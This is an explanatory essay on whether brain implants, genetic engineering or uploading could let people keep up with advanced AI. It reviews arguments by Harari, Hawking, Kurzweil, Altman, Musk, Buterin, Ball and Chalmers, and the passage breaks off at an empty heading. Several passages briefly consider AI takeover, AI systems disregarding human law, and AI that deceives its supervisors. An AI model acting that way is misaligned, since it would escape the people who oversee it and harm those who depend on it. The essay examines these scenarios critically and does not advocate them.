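# Could human enhancement let people compete with advanced AI?

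## What would it mean for people to upgrade themselves to keep up with AI?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above the normal human range or to add abilities people do not normally have. For decades, the debate about it dealt mostly with drugs, sport and genetics. As artificial intelligence has advanced, some writers and entrepreneurs have argued that people will need to alter their brains or genes, or move their minds onto computers, to keep up with machines. The most widely read account of where this might lead is *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

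### Harari's claim

Harari starts from the decline of famine, plague and war. The Financial Times review *Planet of the Apps* (2016) cites his comparison of deaths in 2012, when violence killed about 620,000 of the 56 million people who died and diabetes killed about 1.5 million. As the old threats recede, he argues, humanity will choose new targets, probably immortality, happiness and divinity. He qualifies these terms, and the economist Robin Hanson quotes the qualifications in *On Homo Deus*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. Harari's immortals could still die in a war or an accident, and he does not expect science to double life expectancy to 150 within the century.

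Harari argues that to abolish old age and misery, people would have to control the workings of their own bodies and brains. Anyone with that much control could also change strength, mood or intelligence more or less at will. The pursuit of long life and happiness would therefore also bring godlike powers, which he calls "divinity", and the people who had them would be a new kind of human, *Homo deus*.

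He describes three routes. One, biological engineering, would rewrite genes, rewire brain circuits and alter the body's chemistry. He expects much from it because fairly small changes in genes, hormones and neurons separate *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, from *Homo sapiens*, who builds spaceships, so a few more changes might carry people as far again. The analogy supports the view that small changes can have large effects, but it doesn't show that anyone knows which changes to make. Natural selection needed well over a million years to produce the last set.

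Cyborg engineering would join the body to devices. Harari imagines a doctor who operates in Tokyo, in Chicago and on a space station without leaving her office in Stockholm, because her mind controls the instruments in each place. He says the change has begun, citing monkeys that move bionic limbs through electrodes in their brains, paralysed patients who operate computers by thought, and several hundred Stockholm office workers who had microchips in their hands to open doors and work photocopiers. None of these devices makes anyone think better, which competing with AI would seem to require.

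Engineering non-organic beings would replace the living brain with software. In an NPR interview, MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?*, Harari called this the most extreme path. It is also the hardest to describe as people upgrading themselves. An AI built from scratch might succeed humanity, but it would not upgrade anyone. A person could take this route only if the software somehow continued that person's mind. Hanson complained that Harari had overlooked this possibility, the emulation of human brains.

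Harari writes that robots will not exterminate *Homo sapiens*, because people are likely to upgrade themselves "step by step" and merge with robots and computers on the way. He also writes that the same technologies might make people irrelevant, since computers that could work out how to overcome ageing and death would probably be able to replace people at every task. Both claims could be true if only some people upgrade. In his 2017 talk *Homo Deus* at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Harari expected technology to upgrade "at least some of us", which leaves room for a small enhanced elite beside a mass of people whom the economy no longer needs. But if the computers that make radical upgrading possible can already outdo people at everything, people would upgrade only after falling behind, and the upgrade would have to be large enough to close the gap.

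It is hard to tell how firmly Harari believes any of this. He says in the book that he is predicting what humanity will try to achieve, whether or not it succeeds, and he calls the prediction "a way of discussing our present choices". He would be glad if readers chose differently and proved him wrong. He ended the Carnegie Council talk by saying that he was offering possibilities, not forecasts. Yet earlier in that talk he had called it very likely that *Homo sapiens* would disappear within a century or two, and in answer to a question he said he would stand behind his prediction that AI will transform the job market. Publishers Weekly, in its review of *Homo Deus*, also noted that he promises possibilities but then builds a strong case for one outcome.

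Hanson argued that many of Harari's claims are too weak to dispute. If algorithms come to know everything, for example, then perhaps they will rule, but that is a big "if". He said the strong claims, such as the step-by-step merger and a world changed beyond recognition within the century, come with no argument that a critic could examine. Harari suggests that experts who call engineered babies or human-level AI "very far away" may mean twenty years, but Hanson replied that many plainly mean centuries. He also rejected the idea that present-day minds cannot grasp what re-engineered minds would do, because researchers already understand a good deal about how the features of a mind affect behaviour and can learn more.

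Hanson appears to be right about the merger. Harari's disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he is forecasting dates, but it does not supply the missing argument, and calling the merger "likely" is still a claim about probability. Support for that claim has to come from what the technologies can do and from the writers who argue for merging in detail.

### Enhancement, augmentation and tools

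In the NPR interview, Harari said that people have, in a way, started merging with their smartphones. That stretches the word "merging", since a person can lose a phone or switch it off and still have much the same memory. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish more carefully between enhancements and tools. They count a technological intervention as an enhancement if it improves some part of a person's functioning beyond what is normal, or if it gives the person a capability that people normally lack. A tool helps a person get a result without changing how the person functions. Their example is a calculator, which gives the answer to a long multiplication but doesn't make its user better at arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for her.

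Augmentation is a wider term than enhancement. It covers any improvement in a person's results from technology, whether or not the person's own abilities change, so it includes both enhancements that improve results and tools such as calculators. Erler and Müller use the term "intellectual augmentation" and confine it to decision-making and mental performance. Much of what people now do with AI augments them the way a calculator does. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot may produce a better contract without becoming a better lawyer.

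A medical implant can be both a therapy and an enhancement. Suppose that a paralysed woman has electrodes in her brain that let her move a cursor by thought. The implant is therapeutic because it lets her use a computer again, but it does so through an ability that healthy people lack. Erler and Müller call such cases therapeutic enhancements. They include COVID-19 vaccines in this group, because a vaccine protects health by conferring an immunity that is not part of the normal human condition. Their definition does not require the woman to use the computer faster than somebody with a working hand. An ability can therefore be outside the normal human range without giving its owner an advantage over other people or machines.

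Most hopes of going further rest on three technologies. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Embryo selection means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation based on their genes. Uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, would mean running a working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Of the three, only a BCI would let a living adult change and carry on as before. Embryo selection can benefit only people who are not yet born, and philosophers dispute whether an upload would be the same person as the original.

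### Three ways of competing

"Competing with AI" can mean at least three things, and Harari's talk touches on all of them. The most familiar is earning a living. Harari argues that the new jobs that optimists usually expect to replace those lost to automation will help only if people do them better than computers, and he saw no guarantee of that even for programming. Strictly, the test is whether a person is worth her wage. An employer may prefer a machine that does the job slightly worse if it costs a hundredth as much, and may keep a person if customers want one.

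People also compete for power. Harari argues that governments in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, including dictatorships, paid for mass schooling and health care because they needed millions of capable soldiers and workers. Once machines do the fighting and producing, that incentive weakens. He fears the growth of a "useless class" with no economic or military value and so no political power. That last inference is the weakest, because pensioners in democracies do little paid work and no fighting but have plenty of influence through their votes. Harari's fear is better founded where rulers do not depend on votes, or where votes lose much of their influence because the state no longer needs voters' cooperation.

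Supervising AI systems requires people to understand them well enough to notice when they go wrong. Harari gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. The staff cannot tell the customer why, because the bank adopted the algorithm to find patterns that people cannot see. He expected people to stay in control in the short term, but thought that algorithms might eventually become so sophisticated that authority would pass to them even from the elite. Supervisors do not have to match the system's abilities, just as an auditor does not have to be able to run the company, but they do need to follow its work closely enough to catch a serious error or a deception.

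Success in one of these contests does not guarantee success in another. A shareholder in an AI company may have great power without understanding any of its products, and an engineer who understands a system thoroughly may still lose her job to it. Likewise, an implant that let a worker issue commands faster might raise her output and pay, but it would not help her judge whether a machine's plan was safe.

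### What AI can do in late 2026

AI models now do best on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, tracks a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the work with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. However, Fithian calculates that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released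 in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments without stating the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, the software around the model that manages its notes and actions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a harness that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

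AI models do worse on tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research institute Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening. But models are also improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

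## How does the argument for merging with machines run?

Harari called it likely that people would merge with machines but gave little argument for it. Several people who build AI and brain implants have tried to supply one, as have some writers on philosophy and policy. None of them sets the reasoning out in numbered steps, but most of what they say fits this pattern:

1. AI will surpass people who have not enhanced themselves.
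2. People whom AI surpasses will lose income, power or safety.
3. Technology can raise human abilities fast enough and far enough to prevent that loss.
4. The beings with the raised abilities will still be us.
5. Therefore, people should merge with machines.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Even if they are all true, something else might prevent the loss with fewer drawbacks, such as laws that protect people who have fallen behind, AI systems that care about them, or a long delay in building advanced AI. Anyone who recommends merging therefore has to show that the alternatives are worse or infeasible. Premise 3 also depends on the pace of AI, because an enhancement that would keep a person level with one generation of models may not keep them level with the next.

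### The Hawking and Kurzweil exchange

In September 2001, the German magazine Focus published an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (2001) reported him as saying that humans who hoped to compete with artificial intelligence would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering, and Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), in the Observer, reported the same advice. Further down, both articles also quoted his call for a direct connection between brain and computer. Both reported him as saying that people should pursue genetic engineering if they wanted biological systems to stay superior to electronic ones.

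KurzweilAI.net, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, then asked Hawking for his original words, and *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) printed them. Focus had asked him whether humanity's more likely successor was robots with superior intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. Hawking answered that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because a change to the genetic code would take about 18 years to show its effect, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he concluded, "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain". So Hawking's original answer treated the slowness of genetic change as a reason to look beyond genetic engineering. Angelica blamed the confusion on translation from English into German and back.

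Eighteen years contain 12 periods of 18 months, and 12 doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096. On Hawking's figures, computers would become about 4,000 times faster, with 4,000 times the memory, while one genetically altered baby grew up. (The Observer had him saying that computers double their performance every month. That would mean 216 doublings in 18 years, and a factor of about 10 to the power of 65.)

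A 4,000-fold gain in speed does not make a machine 4,000 times as intelligent, because a bad program is still bad when it runs faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a related point about hardware-based forecasts in *The Singularity*, arguing that the biggest obstacle to human-level AI was software and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms. But Hawking's objection to genetic engineering does not depend on the exact rate of improvement in machines. Parents would have to choose their child's genes about 18 years before the child could compete with anyone, and guess what the machines of that time could do.

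Kurzweil had already replied on 5 September, before his website learned of the error. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow", because machines would pass human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults would be quicker, though he noted that nobody had yet mastered it. He thought this would fail too, because a brain built from DNA would always be slow and limited beside what AI could become. Electronic circuits, he said, were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons, and the brain had no port for downloading knowledge. Better genes might improve the brain's design somewhat, but it would still run on slow electrochemistry.

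The 100 million figure compares the speed of individual components, and a brain makes up for slow components by using a great many at once. Kurzweil put the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion. So the ratio does not measure how much faster a machine would solve a given problem. His argument about copying is stronger. A machine can instantly pass what it has learned to other machines, while each engineered child would have to learn it from the beginning.

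Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about brain links. He proposed to make them with nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery and communicate wirelessly with neurons throughout it. No one has yet built such a system. He expected the links to keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until about the middle of this century. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would end up more than 99.999% nonbiological. If a mind began as half brain and half machine, and the machine half doubled every 18 months (Hawking's rate) while the brain stayed the same, the machine's share would pass 99.999% after 17 doublings, or about 25 years.

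This did not trouble Kurzweil, who saw advanced AI as the next step of a "human-technology civilization", but it should trouble anyone who hopes to keep up with AI as a person. If the living brain contributes a thousandth of a percent of the thinking, people have kept pace only if the rest of the system counts as part of them. As the machine supplies more of the mind, premise 3 becomes easier to satisfy and premise 4 harder to defend.

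### What merging is meant to prevent

Hawking and Kurzweil both treated this as a race, but Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, was more worried about a fight. In *The Merge* (2017), he writes that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, "they are going to have conflict". He therefore calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and hopes for one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. He guesses that humanity will otherwise be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

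Altman accepts premise 1 with hardly any qualification. He says that unless people destroy themselves first, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. But whether people could merge in time depends on which arrives first. If superhuman AI came fifty years before useful implants, all of his predictions would come true and the merger would still be too late.

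Altman also defines merging very broadly, and thinks it has already begun with phones and social media feeds. People could put electrodes in their brains, he writes, or they "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". But close friends can still want incompatible things, and members of a team can care about each other without any of them becoming more intelligent. On Altman's account, shared concern would prevent the conflict, and engineers might be able to give an AI that concern without brain implants. Implants that greatly raised human intelligence would not by themselves stop people and AI from fighting over who was in charge, since intelligent people already fight each other. The fear of conflict is therefore at least as good a reason to build AI that cares about people as to merge with it.

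Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, worries about conflict too. He told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots* describes an earlier talk in which he said he feared people would become robots' pets and called for a "neural lace" in the brain. But he presents merging as a fix for slow human communication. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he says that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He says a machine that communicates at terabits per second would find this "like talking to a tree" and might get bored. Neuralink's long-term aim is to speed up communication between people and machines.

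A faster link would matter only if the AI had some reason to listen to people. Musk suggests in the podcast that people might serve as a source of will. He says the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with basic drives. Yet the cortex spends much of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system. In his account, phones and computers form a third layer that already works for the other two. In a benign future, superintelligent AI might likewise use its intelligence to get people what they want.

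The comparison is ingenious, but it leaves out why the cortex behaves this way. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without it. An AI that does not need a human body would serve human wishes only if its makers had given it that motive, and a fast connection would not provide one. "Keeping up" is also an odd description of the result, because in Musk's picture the AI does nearly all the thinking and the person provides the goals. Such a person might be safe and even powerful, but she would not be competing with AI the way a worker competes with a machine.

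Musk's timetable also bears on premise 3. He wants Neuralink to treat people with brain or spinal cord damage first, because a new device always carries some risk and these patients have the most to gain. He would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. That is a sensible way to develop a medical device, but AI would keep improving during those years. However, Musk hopes to give patients faster communication than healthy people have, so the first enhanced people might be patients.

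Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, offers the most complete version of the argument because he explains why he rejects the alternatives. *My techno-optimism* (2023) first considers a single global organisation that would build superintelligence safely for everyone. Buterin doubts that people would trust it. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise highly advanced AI with a decade's head start or have AI delayed by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small, and the respondents were people who saw his posts, not a sample of the public. The results suggest that many respondents would have preferred delay to merging, though he did not ask them that.

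Buterin next considers a world with many competing AI systems, none strong enough to dominate. He doubts it would last, citing his experience with Ethereum, where developers tried to keep any single piece of software from running most of the network. It took deliberate, coordinated effort to cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45%. Among superintelligent systems that can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead so quickly that nothing could restore the balance. Buterin says that even if the balance held, people would be the AIs' pets.

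That leaves cooperation between people and AI. Buterin begins with modest examples, such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture, but he argues that such tools will not be enough. Unless a world government can stop every small group with some processors and laptops, he says, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and nobody using tools by hand could compete with it. He therefore proposes brain-computer interfaces, which would cut communication delays from seconds to milliseconds, then biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps finally uploading. According to FXStreet (2023), he wants people to keep "meaningful agency" over the world.

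Buterin's own figures make it hard to see how a brain-computer interface would achieve that. It would remove the delay in typing and reading but would not make the person think faster. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, waiting for one second of human thought is like a person waiting 17 minutes. An AI that needed a human to approve each decision would be far slower than the same AI on its own. Buterin's argument against tools also applies to merging. If no one can stop small groups from building superintelligence, no one can stop them from building it without merging a human into it. Merged people would be safe only if they could match the unmerged machines, and that would depend on the later steps, which Buterin says "admittedly get weird". He also mentions common worries that these steps are irreversible and that powerful people might gain most from them.

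Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries more about how much people would have to manage than about a rival AI. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he predicts that everyone will soon direct the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then 100, then 1,000. These workers might interact in ways that their owners could not follow in detail. He thinks that augmenting people's brains is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with the resulting flood of information and invention. Musk proposes surgery, but Ball expects devices that stay outside the skull, such as earphones that detect electrical activity in the brain. He also accepts that a better user interface might be enough, since writing changed how people think without changing the brain's hardware.

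Ball admits that he has no idea whether any of this would let people keep pace, but he argues that they may well lose their primacy if they do not try. This claim is weaker than premise 3 and easier to defend, because something unlikely to work can be worth trying when little is at risk. That reasoning applies to earphones, which a person can take off, but not to brain surgery, which is much riskier, or to uploading, which might kill the person. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, Ball also argues in another piece that a merger would tie human and AI interests together, which brings him closer to Altman.

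Ball believes that each person has the right to decide whether to merge, and he is sceptical of regulation. But he expects people who merge to outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that governments would probably have to protect people who opted out. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix described the same pressure at the TED conference in 2026. According to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he told the audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first, and that the rest of them would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in. If Phoenix and Ball are right, competition with other people could push people to merge whether or not merging helps anyone compete with AI. For example, everyone in an office might get an implant to keep up with their colleagues and still lose their work to AI.

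These men would judge the same device differently. Suppose a headset let an accountant supervise twice as many AI workers. Ball would have reason to count it as progress, because the accountant could handle more complexity. It would satisfy Altman's hope only if it also gave her and the AI some common purpose. Musk would ask how many bits per second it carried, and Buterin would ask whether she was still making the decisions or merely approving them.

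### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers asks what place people could have in a world with AI well beyond the human level. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He sees four options for people in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers says little about extinction, which is plainly bad for us. Under isolation, people would have little or no contact with advanced AI, and one or both groups might live in virtual worlds of their own. He thinks many people would find this unattractive because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people would share a world with AI as lesser beings. He suspects this would be unworkable because the AI would run enormously faster, and he fears it would make human lives much less significant. He grants it might be more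 appealing if the AI valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer people to be the AI's peers. He therefore favours integration, in which "we become superintelligent systems ourselves" by enhancing our brains, or by emulating them on computers and then enhancing the emulations.

Chalmers's case against inferiority is the weakest part of this reasoning. "Inferiority" covers everything from the life of a farm animal to that of a well-loved child in a prosperous family. Most people already live among others who are better than they are at nearly everything they do, and they do not usually conclude that their lives are insignificant. Chalmers could reply that people can still understand and talk to the best surgeon or chess player, whereas a mouse cannot follow a human conversation. That distinction is fair, but it makes his objection much stronger against a gap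 as large as the one between mice and humans than against AI that is merely better than people at most jobs.

His preference for integration is also explicitly about self-interest. He thinks human-based AI would have a good chance of sharing human values, imperfect as they are, and that people might survive in it. He finds the moral case less clear, and can see it going either way if the choice is between enhancing human beings and creating an objectively better species. Advocates who say that people "should" merge tend not to separate self-interest from morality.

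Chalmers thinks that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, people would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning it and running the result on a computer. Kurzweil expects much the same outcome. On this view, an implant like those Musk's company makes could be a step along the way but could not keep a person level with AI permanently.

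Chalmers advised that human-based AI should come first if possible, but he warned that other kinds of research might well produce AI sooner. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The leading models of 2026 are software trained on large amounts of data, not copied or enhanced brains. The order he hoped for now looks unlikely unless governments delay AI until enhanced people exist.

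Chalmers allows that people who had fallen behind could merge later, with help from AI systems designed to value human enhancement. But merging at that stage would be poor protection, because only an AI that cared about people would have a reason to raise them to its own level, and such an AI would be unlikely to harm them anyway. People might still want to merge because they would rather be peers than dependants, which is the reason Chalmers gives.

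### Which premise each critic denies

Chalmers's paper drew 26 contributions to a symposium, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, about seven came from wholehearted sceptics about rapid growth to superintelligence, and three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. Their objections bear on premise 1.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that machines belong to a limited class of computing systems and can never create a system of a higher class. Chalmers replied that a single class can include intelligence ranging from that of mice to Einstein's, so AI could go far beyond people without leaving its class. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each generation of AI might improve on the last by a smaller amount, so that the total approaches a ceiling, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Chalmers answered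 that he had stipulated a minimum gain at each step. This meets the formal objection but does not show that a smarter designer will always achieve that minimum, and he concedes that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon.

Even if one of these critics is right, AI could still outcompete accountants and programmers. The argument for merging does not require superintelligence, only AI that is better than people at the things their income, power or safety depends on. A ceiling slightly above the human level would allow that. Premise 1 is already true of some abilities, such as research-level mathematics, but is still a forecast for others.

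Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Harari's claims about merging, gives the best reason to doubt premise 2. He compares conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations. Older people lose their advantage over younger ones, but they protect themselves with contracts and laws and can pay the young to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replies that people might have too little to offer in payment, since AI systems could gain much more by acting otherwise. He adds that systems far more powerful than people might have little incentive to respect human law, and points out that invading societies have often shown little respect for the laws of the people they invaded.

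Hanson is more persuasive about income than about power or safety. A retired person can be less productive than nearly everyone around her and still live comfortably on savings and a pension. But the retiree relies on banks and courts that younger people run and broadly respect. If AI systems or their owners came to run those institutions, her comfort would depend on their goodwill. Hanson's answer is sound as long as those in power keep following the law, and much of premise 2 is a fear that they won't.

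Several critics have attacked premise 3. When the Observer reported Hawking's supposed advice, Sue Mayer, the director of the research group Genewatch, told the paper that it was naive to think that genetic engineering would help people stay ahead of computers. Kurzweil agreed with her about genes but not about brain links. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that uploading, the most radical route, would be very difficult because neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that a computer could simulate the adaptation too, given enough detail, and that he saw no barrier in principle to doing so within centuries. He estimated that simulating individual cells and their connections very well would take until roughly the end of this century, the rest of the brain's structure another century, and the body and its surroundings a century after that.

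That may be enough to show that uploading is possible, but premise 3 is about whether it would arrive in time. A technology that arrived in the twenty-third century would not help anyone compete with systems that improve noticeably within a year. Musk and Kurzweil offered dates that could be early enough to matter, but Kurzweil's nanobots have not appeared, and he did not expect them to let people keep up with AI for more than a few decades.

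People could also improve without implants or altered genes. In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add about 90 points in 300 years. He said such a gain might take people beyond the cleverest humans of today, but not as far beyond them as humans are beyond mice. Someone in an audience at Berkeley suggested, perhaps as a parody, that a sufficiently good teacher could teach even better teachers, who would teach better ones still, leading to an education explosion. Chalmers suspected that the brain's limited capacity would bring diminishing returns. Better teaching would not increase that capacity, whereas engineers can give an AI model more computing power.

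Critics' objections vary most on premise 4. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that a person could survive even gradual uploading. Chalmers thinks that gradual uploading has at least as good a chance of preserving the person as any other method. The philosopher Sarah Pessin accepts that people will change and survive but regrets what they will lose. Pessin (2026) calls the next ten years the "Cyborg Slide", in which people will gain new abilities but lose parts of their humanity.

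The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary on Altman's essay, raises the stranger possibility that people could fuse with one another. Altman assumes that humans and machines will keep multiplying as one large team, whereas science fiction has often imagined advanced technology fusing people into fewer and fewer minds. If two people fused into one, they would form the single team Altman describes, but it would be hard to say whether either of them was still alive.

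Much of the disagreement depends on who "us" refers to. Kurzweil is talking about human-technology civilisation, which he says is taking the next step in evolution, so he can count an almost entirely nonbiological mind as a success for humanity, provided that it grew out of human thought. Chalmers asks whether a particular person would wake up afterwards, as a patient considering an operation would. Premise 4 could be true in Kurzweil's sense and false in the patient's.

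## Is there a sharp line between enhanced and unenhanced people?

One defence of the claim that merged people would still be "us" is that there is no point at which they would stop being us. This defence fits Harari's picture of people upgrading themselves step by step, because if every step is small, no one can say which one turned *Homo sapiens* into something else. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand could be a heap.

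### The argument with numbers

Suppose an ordinary woman reads 250 words a minute with full understanding, and each of a series of treatments makes her 1% faster. After one treatment she reads 252.5 words a minute, a change she would not notice. After 70 treatments she reads twice as fast. After 232 she reads ten times as fast (1.01^232 ≈ 10.06) and finishes a 100,000-word novel in 40 minutes instead of nearly seven hours. If no single 1% gain can turn an ordinary human being into a new kind of being, she is still an ordinary human being.

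The same reasoning works in reverse. If we call the woman who reads a novel in 40 minutes a new kind of being and take away her gains one at a time, no single loss seems enough to make her ordinary. A woman who reads 250 words a minute must then be a new kind of being too. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the reasoning contains a mistake, even if it is hard to find.

Reading speed suits the example because "ten times as fast" has a clear meaning. Intelligence is harder to compare this way because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. A score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100, and nobody knows what 1% more intelligence would be. Anyone who applies the argument to intelligence has to assume that intelligence increases without sudden jumps.

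### Therapy and enhancement

The most familiar proposal is to draw the line between treating illness and improving on health. But the therapeutic enhancements that Erler and Müller describe, such as vaccines and implants for paralysed people, fall on both sides of it. These count fully as both treatment and improvement, so they are not borderline cases like those in the grains of sand example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* treats the distinction between treatment and enhancement as logically clear, and says the dispute is over how to use it and whether it matters morally. For example, modafinil is a treatment when a doctor prescribes it for narcolepsy, but an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to stay awake before an exam.

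The line between enhanced and unenhanced people is blurred mainly because it is unclear what counts as normal. Suppose that two boys will each grow to 160 centimetres without help, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. The same injections would add the same height to each. A doctor who treats only the boy with the deficiency can say that the other has no disease, but would find it harder to explain why the other has less to gain. What counts as normal also changes. Once nearly everyone has a vaccine, immunity is normal, so an intervention that counted as an enhancement for the first person who had it may not count as one for the last.

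Bostrom and Savulescu (2009), in *Human enhancement ethics*, argue that anyone who draws a line here needs an intelligible, non-arbitrary account of enhancement, and that the line must match a moral difference. The distinction between therapy and enhancement is fairly clear, but it matches moral differences much less well, as the example of the two boys shows.

### Tools and selves

Another proposal is that enhancements must be internal to the person. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* argues that without some requirement of this kind, the concept would cover technology in general, but that "internal" is hard to define. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) observes that people have always augmented themselves with things like lenses, drugs and weapons. Newer technologies differ in the size of their effect and in how much they alter the body or integrate with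 it, as when a bionic arm connects to its wearer's nerves.

Whether a device is inside the body is a poor test of whether it enhances someone, though the skin is an obvious place to draw the line. The Stockholm office workers Harari describes had microchips in their hands that did nothing a card in a pocket could not do. Spectacles correct sight continuously from outside the body.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who favoured integration with AI in Chalmers's case, went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before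 he looked it up. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Clark developed the idea in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that human brains have always been ready to make outside tools part of their thinking.

Erler and Müller list the conditions that Clark set out in 2010 for an object to count as part of a person's mind: it must be reliably available and regularly used, the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and its information must be easy to reach when needed. They imagine a man called Theodore who always has an AI moral adviser on his phone and always takes its advice without hesitation. If Clark's conditions are the right ones, Theodore himself is reasoning about ethics when the adviser does.

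This result is uncomfortable because of the condition of automatic acceptance. A lawyer who checks every clause a chatbot drafts is using a tool, while one who signs the draft unread is closer to having extended her mind. By this standard, the better people supervise an AI system, the less they have merged with it. One reasonable reply is that Otto's notebook records things he has already learned, whereas the chatbot supplies conclusions its user never reached. A simpler objection is that an object can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it, just as the air in a room affects her breathing without being part of her lungs.

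All three of Clark's conditions come in degrees, because a phone can be more or less reliable and its owner can trust it more or less. The extended mind thesis therefore makes the boundary of the self harder to draw, but it does not make anyone more capable. Otto reaches the museum at the same time whether or not philosophers count his notebook as part of his mind.

### Species

Enhanced people could become a new species, as Harari's phrase *Homo deus* suggests, without a sharp line between them and unenhanced people. Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. This definition doesn't identify a first member of a species, because every child belongs to the same species as its parents. Yet about two million years ago, or some 80,000 generations at 25 years each, the ancestors of living people were *Homo erectus* or something much like it.

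The same blurring occurs among living animals. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but the two that meet where it closes in the south rarely do. These two behave like separate species, even though a chain of interbreeding neighbours connects them.

Even a sharp species boundary would do little to separate enhanced people from unenhanced ones. A brain implant changes no genes, so someone with one would still be *Homo sapiens*, however much she could do. A genetic change that stopped a group from having children with anyone outside it could create a new species without making its members any cleverer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, adds that it would be odd to need a biologist to find out how much a being matters morally.

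### Why large differences survive

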